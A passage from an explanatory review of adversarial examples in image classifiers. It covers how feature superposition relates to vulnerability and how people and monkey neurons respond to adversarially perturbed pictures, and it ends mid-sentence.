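Gorton and Lewis tested the hypothesis on the same kind of model, using 100 features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 copies, varying the share of active features from 100% to 10%. Their attack added a little noise and then took one gradient step, again with a tenth of the input's length. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. The dip remains unexplained, but a likely reason is that each feature in a pair overlaps only with its opposite, and this overlap is negative, so the ReLU removes most of the interference.

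Sparsity is an imperfect way to control superposition because it also changes the inputs under attack. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should make sparse models look more robust, because fewer of their ReLUs are active, and should therefore hide part of superposition's effect on robustness.

They then ran the experiment in the other direction, adversarially training models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these models stored fewer features per dimension. In a pair of models they examined closely, the average overlap was about half as large after adversarial training. But the robust models often resisted attacks better than expected from their number of features per dimension, so the arrangement of the features must also matter.

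Gorton and Lewis tested full-sized networks using ResNet-18 models trained on ImageNet with perturbations limited to a total length of 0, 1, 3 or 5. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a few entries from a long learned dictionary. With the same number of entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they cannot think of another cause. Another possible cause is that a robust network ignores fine detail, so its activity would vary in simpler ways and be easier to compress regardless of how its features overlap.

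Attacked images also activated more dictionary entries. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under projected gradient descent, but only to 128 under the fast gradient sign method. Interference would produce such a rise, but any unusual input might too if the dictionary was built for ordinary images.

### Attacks that follow the overlaps

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) makes the test more convincing by using a toy model with real classes. Each of k classes has its own block of input numbers, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. A linear network has to squeeze the whole input through m dimensions before scoring each class. Because the correct answer can be computed even for a perturbed input, the researchers could count an attack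 as successful only if it changed the network's answer and left the correct one unchanged.

For this network they derived the best perturbation from class j towards class k:

$$\delta\propto W_e^{T}(w_k-w_j)$$

Here W_e is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_k and w_j are the directions the network uses to detect the two classes. The attack changes each input value in proportion to its overlap with the difference between those directions, so an attack from class 2 to class 6 also alters the evidence for classes 1, 3 and 5.

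Projected gradient descent found almost exactly these perturbations. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. High similarity is expected here, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and the attack follows gradients. Square Attack is a better test because it uses no gradients. Its perturbations had a similarity of 0.55 in the largest model, which is still far above chance.

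The experiments that removed superposition are stronger evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful adversarial example. Robust accuracy fell as more classes had to share each dimension:

| Size of the network | One class per dimension | Two classes per dimension | Three classes per dimension | Four classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
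| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes also make the task harder, but that cannot be the whole explanation. A network with ten classes in five dimensions had 87.2% robust accuracy, while one with only six classes in two dimensions had 31.0%.

### How correlations in the data affect transfer

Interference does the most damage when two overlapping features are active together. Elhage and colleagues found that their model therefore placed features that often occur together at right angles if it had enough dimensions. With fewer dimensions it put them side by side, and with fewer still it merged them. Features that rarely occurred together tended to overlap, often pointing in opposite directions. The statistics of the data can determine which features interfere.

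Stevinson and colleagues tested how this affects transfer by training models from different random starting weights on three kinds of data. In the first, all inputs were independent. In the second, the classes came in pairs that tended to be active together. In the third, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together.

| Data | Similarity of arrangements, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Attacks that transferred |
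|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Ring | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98% |

The similarity scores compare two models by the overlap between each pair of classes. The scores are unaffected by rotation, as they should be, because rotating all the directions together changes neither the overlaps nor the best attack.

The first row is the most relevant to the dispute about predictive patterns. All the models in that row learned the same rule from the same kind of data, so they relied on the same evidence. Attacks still almost never transferred between them, because each model had its own arrangement of overlaps. In this setting, then, attacks don't transfer just because models use the same useful patterns. If photographs work like the ring, with fur, ears and eyes regularly appearing together, separately trained networks should develop similar overlaps and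 share adversarial examples. They should share fewer if their training sets combine the same objects and parts in different ways.

This account may be too simple for realistic data. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained models to compress lists of the words that occur in internet texts. They found that the usual view of interference, as noise that a network must minimise and filter out, is incomplete when features are correlated. Related words formed clusters, especially with weight decay. If some overlaps help a network on ordinary inputs, removing them to gain robustness would also worsen its performance on those inputs.

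### From toy models to image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the ten class scores. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes it was not aimed at. For example, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten.

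The overlaps evidently shape what an attack does to the other classes. They had much less influence on whether it succeeded:

| Dimensions before the class scores | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

With ten dimensions, the classes had room to avoid interference, and the average overlap between them fell from 0.61 to 0.12. The attack still made the network misclassify most pictures. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability is not a general effect of low capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures rose along with accuracy on clean ones. But the figures are also evidence against interference in the last layer being the main cause. The experiment did not control the earlier layers, where features may still overlap.

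In another test, they left out the narrow layer and increased weight decay, which reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that ordinary regularisation might therefore create vulnerabilities. But this correlation measures the pattern of an attack's side effects, and Galloway and colleagues found that weight decay made networks for enlarged digits more robust.

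The most direct challenge comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They measured each dictionary entry's share p_i of a layer's total activity and converted the shares to an effective number of features:

$$F=e^{-\sum_i p_i\log p_i}$$

Twenty entries with equal shares give F = 20, and rarely used entries add little. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce superposition.

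Adversarial training raised the effective number of features in some cases and lowered it in others. The number as much as doubled on simple two-class tasks but fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. It fell in narrow networks and rose in wide ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in the deep layers increased up to fourfold.

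This may be compatible with the ImageNet result from Gorton and Lewis, because a network of the same design has less spare capacity when it sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. But the two groups used different indirect measures, and Bereska and colleagues caution that theirs depends on the quality of the autoencoder and is better suited to comparisons than to absolute counts. If their measure is roughly right, a network can become more robust while storing more features in the same number of dimensions. It might do this by arranging the features better, which would fit the finding that some toy models were more robust than expected from their feature counts.

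Superposition also cannot be necessary for adversarial examples. The linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s stores only one direction, yet the fast gradient sign method fooled it almost every time. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient.

### Whether fragile features or lack of room comes first

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it makes a network drop non-robust features, which an attacker can easily change, and so leaves fewer features to store.

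The main experiment uses the model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. It multiplies 30 features by 6 and labels them robust, and multiplies the other 70 by 0.2 and labels them non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity. At the two highest levels, standard training kept all 100, so the attacks used in adversarial training must have caused the model to drop the 70 features there.

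The sizes involved make the exact match less surprising. An attack a tenth as long as the average input is about 1 long, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can erase or fake any weak feature several times over. The network also loses little by ignoring weak features. Because the model has no labels, "non-robust" here means small, which differs from how Ilyas and colleagues used the term.

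Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial training makes networks robust by reducing superposition. In the planted data, however, the 70 features were fragile before any network stored them, and superposition fell because the network dropped them. Adversarial training could therefore reduce superposition even if superposition never caused any vulnerability, which weakens the evidence from robust ResNets.

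An earlier experiment in the same paper fits the original order better. All 100 features had the same size and sparsity, yet adversarial training dropped more of them than standard training did. Nothing in the data made one feature more fragile than another, so any difference between them had to come from how the network arranged them. The dropped features tended to have the more harmful overlaps. But the effect appears only in a middle range of sparsity, and the four sparsity levels tested were chosen from that range.

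Both accounts can also be true of the same network. Standard training encourages a network to store faint predictive patterns. These take up space in its limited dimensions, so even a robust feature, such as a good measure of furriness, may overlap with many others. An attacker could then reverse the faint patterns directly or use them to disturb the measure of furriness. The experiment with planted features doesn't test this last step.

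### Data, capacity and the ratio between them

In the toy models, adversarial vulnerability arises from the relation between the data and the network's capacity. A network trained on the same data is robust if it has a dimension for every feature. A network of the same size is also less vulnerable when features are active most of the time, because it then stores fewer of them. Correlations in the data influence which features overlap, and therefore which attacks work and whether they transfer between networks.

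Larger networks will not necessarily be safe. Stevinson and colleagues point out that a larger network usually learns more features, so the number of features per dimension may not fall. They also note that an ImageNet ResNet-18 represents 1,000 classes in 512 dimensions at its last layer, which makes some overlap there unavoidable.

Superposition makes it harder to separate useful features from adversarial bugs, because one attack can involve both. In the example with 100 overlapping features, half of the best attack's effect came from shifting the target feature and half from interference. If the target feature is a sign of a cat, the first half adds evidence for "cat", and a new network could learn from it, as happened with the relabelled images. The other half consists of patterns that help in recognising other things but not cats, and it would fool only networks with similar overlaps.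 Nakkiran's attack on a single network may have worked by exploiting overlaps that only that network had.

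## Adversarial images shown briefly to people

A perturbation that fools many networks probably changes something that all of them rely on. If the change adds real evidence for the wrong class, people might respond to it too. Elsayed and colleagues tested this in 2018 by showing people each picture for about a sixteenth of a second. They found that perturbations made for neural networks also influenced people, though far less than they influenced networks.

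### Attacking a brain without its gradients

An attacker cannot calculate gradients for a brain, so the experiment had to rely on transfer. Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten networks at once, because Yanpei Liu and colleagues had found in 2016 that an image that fools five networks is more likely to fool a sixth. All ten were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, from the Inception and ResNet families. The attack combined their answers into one probability for the target class t:

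$$P_{ens}(t\mid x)\propto\exp\Big(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\log F_k(t\mid x)\Big)$$

Here F_k(t|x) is the probability that network k gives to class t for picture x. The attack raised the combined probability in steps of 2/255 per colour value. A change that helps with one network but hurts with the other nine adds little to the combined probability, so the attack favours changes that work on all ten. For the main test, the group also discarded any attacked picture that did not fool every network. Nakkiran's attack, by contrast, kept only changes that affected a single network.

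A preprint of the study, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), shows a picture of a cat that looks more like a dog to people as the attack targets more networks. This was one reason to hope that adversarial images would also fool people, although, according to the preprint, such a picture may simply be getting closer to a real picture of a dog.

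The eye posed a separate problem. People see sharply only in about the central 5 degrees of the visual field, while a network receives every pixel equally clearly. An ordinary attack might therefore hide its most effective details where a person cannot make them out. To prevent this, Elsayed and colleagues put a blurring layer in front of each network. The finest detail r that survives the blur depends on the angle θ between a point and the centre of gaze:

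$$r(\theta)=\min(a\,\theta,\;b)$$

The constants a and b come from measurements of macaque vision. Each picture spanned 14.2 degrees, so the middle of each edge was about 7 degrees from where the person was looking. The gradients passed through the blur layer, so the attack could concentrate on details that a person could see. The layer may have been unnecessary, because *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found no reliably strong benefit from it.

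One purpose of the short exposure was to make a weak influence on people's answers detectable. With plenty of time, people label almost every cat and dog correctly, so a weak influence would not show up in their accuracy. At 63 milliseconds, they make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, and a weak influence can change more of their answers.

A short exposure should also make the brain work more like the networks, in which information passes once from the pixels to the label. The visual cortex has many more feedback connections than forward ones, but feedback takes time. The visual system can keep processing a picture after it disappears, so the researchers followed each picture with masks, meaningless patterns that interrupt this processing.

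### The task and its four conditions

The group recruited 38 people from its own institute, none of whom worked with the research team. Each person sat 61 cm from a screen and looked at a cross for half a second to a second. A picture then appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten random black-and-white masks of 20 milliseconds each. The deadline for pressing one of two buttons was a little over two seconds after the masks ended. Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials.

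Every session used one pair of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. The researchers made these by combining ImageNet's much narrower classes, because few people can identify specific breeds such as the Chesapeake Bay retriever. They also removed pictures with obvious clues in colour or brightness, such as large lawns, which almost always appeared with dogs.

| Condition | What the person saw | Budget |
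|---|---|---|
| Clean | A photograph of one of the two classes | none |
| Attacked | Such a photograph, perturbed towards the other class | 32/255 |
| Flipped | Such a photograph, with its perturbation turned upside down before being added | 32/255 |
| Forced error | A photograph of something else, such as an airplane, perturbed towards one of the two classes | 40/255 |

The unaltered pictures show how often people make mistakes at this speed. But if people do worse on the attacked pictures, this could be because any strong pattern makes a picture harder to recognize.

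The flipped condition tests this because a flipped perturbation has the same strength and nearly the same statistics as the original, but its details no longer line up with the object. Flipping almost completely removes the attack's effect on networks. Two networks not used to make the perturbations chose the target class for 57% to 89% of attacked pictures, depending on the pair, and for at most 1.5% of flipped ones.

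In the forced-error condition, people must choose between two wrong answers. For example, someone sorting cats from dogs sees an airplane and must still press "cat" or "dog". If the perturbation only degrades the picture, it gives them no reason to prefer either answer. Half the pictures are perturbed toward "cat" and half toward "dog", so a person who guesses, or who always presses "cat", will choose the targeted class 50% of the time.

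A reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues asked whether people had pressed the wrong button, since the buttons swapped meaning between sessions. The final version of the paper describes labels beside the buttons and practice trials with feedback. Random slips would also move the forced-error result towards 50%, so they cannot have created a bias.

### How much the perturbations changed people's answers

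In the forced-error condition, people chose the targeted class significantly more than 50% of the time for all three pairs. The bias was largest for spiders and snakes and smallest for vegetables. Elsayed and colleagues show these rates and the average accuracy in the other conditions as bars, without printing the numbers.

When the correct answer was available, average accuracy was lower on attacked pictures than on clean ones. It was also lower than on flipped ones. The preprint counts how many people did worse:

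| Pair | People tested | Did worse on attacked than on clean pictures | Did worse on attacked than on flipped pictures | p-value, attacked against flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 | below 0.001 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 | 0.05 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 | below 0.001 |

Each p-value is the probability of a difference in average accuracy at least as large as the one observed if flipping the perturbation had no effect.

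The number of people who did worse on attacked pictures than on flipped ones is weak evidence by itself. If each person were equally likely to do worse on either kind, at least 22 out of 35 would do worse on the attacked pictures about 9% of the time. The corresponding figures are 8% for spiders and snakes and 1% for vegetables. The averages are more informative because they also reflect how much each person's accuracy changed. Veerabadran and colleagues reanalysed the data from all three pairs together and estimated that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on attacked pictures than on flipped ones.

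The p-value for spiders and snakes is on the borderline of statistical significance. But this pair had the fewest participants, and the share who did worse on attacked pictures was slightly higher than for cats and dogs. The pair also produced the largest bias in the forced-error condition. So people were probably no more resistant to these perturbations than to the others, and the experiment measured the drop in accuracy less precisely.

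The same pictures had a much larger effect on networks. The two networks not used to create the attack were 72 to 89 percentage points less accurate on attacked pictures than on flipped ones, even though one of them had been adversarially trained. People shown the pictures briefly are evidently far more robust than these networks, though not immune.

### Response times

In the forced-error condition, people answered fastest when the pair was spiders and snakes, and slowest when it was vegetables. Answers were faster for pairs with a stronger bias, and Elsayed and colleagues report a correlation of −1 between average response time and average bias. They suggest that people were more confident when the perturbation influenced them more.

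That correlation rests on three points, one for each pair. Three unrelated averages would fall in exactly the reverse order one time in six, and the pairs differ in many other ways. For example, spiders and snakes might be easier to tell apart. The researchers also saw the pattern within pairs, where quicker answers tended to go to the targeted class more often. This is better evidence because it compares answers to the same question.

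When the correct class was an option, people instead took longer on attacked pictures than on clean or flipped ones, although only two of these comparisons were statistically significant. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the perturbation competed with the real object in these pictures, which would slow people down. When an altered airplane is shown and "airplane" is not an option, nothing competes with the added evidence for "dog". This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

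### What the controls leave open

The perturbations were easy to see. A budget of 32/255 is four times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and more than 32 times the panda's. The researchers had also compressed the pictures' colour values to the range 40 to 215 to leave room for the changes, so each value could move by up to 18% of that range. In the talk *Adversarial examples for humans*, Elsayed (2021) names the size of the perturbations as one of the study's main limitations and explains that such brief exposures required a strong perturbation. The results therefore do not show whether people respond to changes as faint as those that fool a network, which later experiments examined.

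Strong perturbations also make the flipped control harder to interpret. An attack puts its changes where they most affect the networks' output, perhaps on a dog's muzzle. In the control, the same pattern is turned upside down and may land on the carpet instead. People could then do worse on the attacked picture because the perturbation hides the muzzle, even if they see nothing cat-like in it. Veerabadran and colleagues raise this objection and cite a version of the cat and dog test with no time limit, in which people answered wrongly for 13.5% of attacked pictures and 8.9% of controls. They accept that hidden detail might explain part of the original effect.

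The control has another weakness, because flipping the perturbation changes two things at once. It moves the perturbation off the parts of the object it was made for, and it turns any recognisable shape in the perturbation upside down. If an attack had drawn a faint snake across the picture, for example, flipping might make the snake harder to recognise at a glance. A drop in accuracy is therefore not enough to tell which change matters.

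The forced-error condition avoids most of these problems. Hiding parts of an airplane gives people no reason to answer "dog" when the attack aimed for "dog" and "cat" when it aimed for "cat". The condition is therefore the study's strongest evidence that the perturbations carry information about the target class and that people can use it. But it had no flipped version, so it cannot show whether the information is in the perturbation alone or in how it combines with the picture.

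Another reviewer of the work by Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the bias arose because cats and dogs look alike at a glance. That resemblance would explain many mistakes in every condition, but not why the mistakes tended toward the class the attack targeted. The bias was also largest for spiders and snakes, which do not look much alike.

Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the perturbations broke up some edges, sharpened others, altered textures, and made use of dark areas, where a change of a given size is easier to see. Breaking up an edge removes evidence for the real object, and a new edge or texture can add evidence for the target. Both effects probably contributed to the drop in accuracy. These observations were informal, and the group ran no experiment to separate the effects.

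The attack selected changes that all ten networks responded to, which would have filtered out most adversarial bugs. It also allowed changes of up to 32/255, which can reverse features that are robust at 8/255. The study is therefore good evidence that some of the patterns networks use to tell classes apart also sway people. It provides little evidence about whether people respond to the much fainter patterns from which new networks learned to classify CIFAR-10 photographs.

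### Whether the attack fooled people or changed the object

Elsayed and colleagues argue that a picture of a dog perturbed to look like a cat still shows a dog, so hurried viewers who answer "cat" are wrong. Their reason is that the changes were small enough that people with unlimited time generally still gave the original answer. This is their reply to the possible objection that the picture now shows a cat, which would make "cat" the right answer.

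This standard is reasonable, but it defines the correct answer as whatever people say when they have no time limit. Nobody could then show that an attack fools people with no time limit, because any picture that changed their answer would count as a picture of something else. The paper acknowledges that attempting such an attack would require a better source of truth than human labels.

The preprint includes a picture of a cat altered to look like a dog, which has a strong effect even when people look at it for a long time. The cat's long white whiskers and the original outline of the top of its head remain but are easy to miss. Elsayed and colleagues ask whether the picture is "objectively a dog" or a cat that fools people, and leave the question open. They suggest using tasks with answers that don't depend on anyone's perception, such as mathematics questions.

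### Why unhurried people were generally not fooled

Most of the effect seems to disappear when people take their time. Slides from a talk on the study, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), describe a spider altered to look like a snake. Four of the six people who saw it briefly called it a snake, but none of the 13 who saw it for longer did. The longer viewings came from an email survey after the experiment, so the conditions differed in more than time. One reviewer had suggested measuring how the effect changes with longer exposure, but the group did not do this.

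Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people really are more robust when they have enough time, because signals travel back from later visual areas to earlier ones, or sideways within an area, and correct the first impression. If this is right, engineers might make networks more robust by adding similar connections.

The second possibility is that people with plenty of time to look are also highly vulnerable, but to other perturbations. The ten attacked networks had no feedback, so an attack calculated on them might work on the brain's first pass but fail once feedback begins, because the brain then differs too much from the networks. Attacks calculated on more brain-like models might fool people even after a long look.

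The second explanation has a precedent among networks. Examples made on an ordinary network barely lowered the accuracy of Mądry's adversarially trained one, but examples made on a second adversarially trained network lowered it much more. The first test alone would have made the network seem nearly immune. Researchers have so far tested people only with examples made on systems quite unlike the brain, so people may also be less resistant than they seem.

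To tell the explanations apart, researchers could attack networks that have feedback and show the resulting images to people with no time limit. If the images fooled people, feedback would not be enough to make a visual system robust. If they didn't, the experiment would be inconclusive, because the networks' feedback might differ too much from the brain's.

Extra time allows eye movements as well as feedback. In 63 milliseconds a person cannot move their eyes to a second point, so much of each picture fell outside the sharp centre of vision. With a longer look they can look at the spider's legs one by one and gather more evidence from each part. Some of the recovery may come from these extra glances, which would help even a visual system without feedback.

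## Later tests on people and monkeys

In the brief-viewing experiment, people saw strong perturbations designed to fool ordinary networks for about a sixteenth of a second. Later studies gave people more time, tried much fainter changes, or attacked networks made robust by adversarial training. Others recorded neurons in monkeys looking at altered pictures. People barely respond to changes designed to fool ordinary networks, but similar-sized changes designed to fool robust networks often lead them to report a different object.

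### Guessing a network's label

A fooling image is an adversarial image that does not start from a photograph. It looks like a meaningless pattern to most people, but a network confidently labels it as a familiar object, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested whether people can guess the network's label. Each experiment had about 200 online participants, except the last, which had 400. Participants were told that a machine names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and they had to pick the answer it gave. One version instead asked, "What is this?"

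Zhou and Firestone counted how many people agreed with the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often the average person agreed.

| Images and choice | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
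| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images that look like static, pick one of eight for a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, pick one of the nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
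| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-drawn 3D objects with altered textures, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The first column of percentages makes agreement look almost universal because the threshold for beating chance was low. With 48 labels, two matches in 48 pictures counted as beating chance, and so did half of the people with a single match. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of people guessing at random would have passed. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched the network on even half of the pictures. Still, agreement of 10% is almost five times chance, so people's guesses are related to the network's labels.

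Agreement also varied greatly from picture to picture. One fooling image labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence, and most people agreed with the label. On 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was at or below chance. On average, the network's label was only the ninth or tenth most popular choice.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colour and rough shape. They took ten of the fooling images and offered four labels for each, so the chance rate of agreement with the network was 25%. People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the three wrong labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the wrong labels also suited the picture. A glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, for example, could also be a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. The network was more than 99% confident in its answer with all 1,000 ImageNet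 labels available.

The choice of image mattered just as much. For the same ten labels, the group compared the fooling images that people had rated most and least like the named object. People agreed with the network well above chance on the most similar images and below chance on the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both sets. The group also made static-like images by following a network's gradients. People performed at chance on these overall, and did not do reliably better on any single image.

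Transfer between networks also did not predict transfer to people. The group selected 20 fooling images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. When the choices included suitable wrong labels, people chose the networks' label less often than they would have by chance.

The group picked labels and images that would make agreement hard, so these experiments do not give a typical rate of agreement, but they do show that no single rate exists. People and networks evidently share some crude cues, such as colour and repeated lines. Such a cue is enough for a network to single out one label in 1,000, while people see it as compatible with many.

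Fooling images are also weak evidence about the faint patterns in photographs, since most look nothing like photographs. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, and suggest that the limits of human eyesight may be the reason. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight cannot be the main difference between people and networks, because some attacks visibly change an object's colour or pose.

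### What a forced choice measures

A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is a dog. Zhou and Firestone point out that a classifier cannot make this distinction, because it has to pick a label. People in a forced-choice test also have to pick a label, so someone who picks "bagel" over "pinwheel" for an orange blob may not see a bagel, and would probably never have thought of one without the label.

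A forced choice can also turn a very weak influence into a statistically reliable result. Suppose that a perturbation decides the answer on a fraction q of trials and that people guess between two options on the rest. The share of answers in the perturbation's direction is then

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac{q}{2}$$

If people choose the predicted answer 52% of the time, q is 4%. The same average could come from a slight lean on every trial or from a few pictures that have a strong effect. An experiment with hundreds of people and thousands of answers can establish that the true share is above 50%, but this shows only that the perturbation influences their choices. To show that it fools people, an experiment has to find that they misname a picture when the right name is available.

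### Small perturbations without time pressure

Veerabadran and colleagues used perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and removed the time limit, so the pictures stayed on the screen until the person answered. Each person saw two copies of one picture with different perturbations and chose the copy that looked more like a named class. Because both copies showed the same object, people could not choose between them by recognizing the object, so even a weak influence from the perturbations could affect the choice.

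Three experiments used this method, with almost 400 people in each. The last column covers all four budgets together.

| Picture | Perturbations on the two copies | Question | Choices in the predicted direction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | More cat-like to the networks; less cat-like | Which is more like a cat? | 53–55% |
| Something else | Towards "cat"; the same perturbation mirrored left to right | Which is more like a cat? | 55–57% |
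| Something else | Towards "cat"; towards "truck" | Which is more like a cat? In other blocks: a truck? | 55–57% |

Each design has a weakness. In the first, the perturbation might sharpen one copy and blur the other. In the second, the mirrored perturbation is as strong as the unmirrored one but distorts the picture less visibly. A separate test indicated that people were not choosing by distortion. The third design is the most convincing, although its questions are odd, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat. People gave different answers about the same two copies depending on the class in the question, which neither sharpness nor distortion can explain.

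Even the smallest budget, 2/255, had a reliable effect in all three experiments, though it is more than twice the size of the panda's perturbation. In the cat-and-truck design, people chose the predicted copy 52% of the time at this budget, while a network not used in the attack chose it 85.3% of the time. If the other answers were random guesses, the perturbation determined about 4% of the people's answers and 71% of the network's.

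The altered pictures influenced people, but people still made few mistakes when they had to name single pictures, even at 16/255. The effect did not come from a handful of unusual pictures. However, the networks only loosely predicted which pictures would influence people most, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.29.

The group also compared perturbations from a convolutional network and a transformer that had the same training data and almost the same accuracy. In separate tests, people followed the convolutional network's perturbations 51.5% of the time and the transformer's 52.5%, which is not a reliable difference. When people chose directly between the two at 16/255, they picked the transformer's picture 60% to 63% of the time. The transformer relied slightly more on shape, and its perturbations followed the edges in the picture more closely. But the question always named the class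 that both perturbations targeted, so people may have chosen partly based on which picture had clearer structure.

Veerabadran and colleagues infer that people and networks are sensitive to the same subtle statistics of natural images. They argue that a brain-like design cannot be the main reason for the overlap, because transformers resemble the visual cortex less than convolutional networks do, yet attacks on transformers influence people at least as well. This is good evidence that some of the patterns an attack changes are not specific to one kind of network. It is less clear that image statistics alone are responsible, since both kinds of network also learned from the same labels.

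### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

The brief-viewing experiment left open whether unhurried people are robust in general or only resist perturbations made on systems unlike the brain. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, made perturbations using four versions of a ResNet-50. One had standard training, and the other three had adversarial training with perturbations limited to a total length of 1, 3 or 10. They then showed the pictures to 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds with no mask after it, and people had as long as they liked to choose among nine labels, such as "dog", "bird" and "crab".

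The largest perturbations in the main tests had a length of 30. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, changes each colour value by about 20 of its 255 steps. The change is visible, but random changes of this length do not stop people from recognising the object. By the same measure, two ImageNet photographs are typically 130 apart.

At this length, perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect on people. With perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3, people no longer named the original object in about 90% of their answers. When the perturbations were designed to produce a particular class, people chose that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target class, up to the same length, had no effect.

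The changes were the same length, so the difference must come from their direction. People needed a perturbation about twice as strong as a second robust network did to be disrupted equally. The results also depended on the strength of adversarial training. A training budget of 1 produced perturbations that were less effective on people, and a budget of 10 produced less disruption for a given length.

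The disruption to people's accuracy was about the same for exposures between 100 and 800 milliseconds, whereas most of the effect of ordinary perturbations seems to disappear with longer viewing. This supports the idea that people had looked robust partly because researchers had tested them with the wrong perturbations. However, the exposures were all under a second, so it remains unclear what happens when people have time to study a picture.

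These results go well beyond a slight bias, since most people did not choose the right label even though it was among the nine. But a forced choice can overstate how convincing a picture is. When the attack started from pure noise, people chose the target class 70% of the time, although the pictures for some classes often looked unconvincing.

These people may not have been fooled. If a picture of a dog gains the outline of a beak and wings, "bird" may be a fair description of what it now shows. Gaziv and colleagues describe the perturbations as shortcuts ("wormholes") from one percept to another. This is consistent with a change in what people see, but it doesn't establish whether what they see is wrong.

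In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network to 74% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, then ran a small study in which people labelled the attacked pictures that fooled it. They estimate that roughly one in ten attacked pictures no longer fits its original label, so people would score only about 90% on them. In one picture labelled "horse", for example, people no longer see a horse.

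Researchers usually assume that a small perturbation leaves the true class unchanged. On these tiny pictures, that assumption fails about a tenth of the time at the standard perturbation limit, so a robust accuracy of 75% is about 15 points below human performance, not 25. The share of pictures whose class changes probably depends on the network under attack, since perturbations made on standard networks rarely alter what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network and its training set. Those predictions level off near 90%, about the same as human performance. The match is suggestive, but it compares an extrapolation far beyond any trained network with a small human study.

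### Neurons in the monkey visual cortex

People's answers show only the end of a long process. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, looked inside it by attacking neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. Electrodes recorded the activity at 21 sites, each of which picks up several neighbouring neurons. For site i, with response r to picture x, sensitivity is the largest change that any perturbation within the budget can cause:

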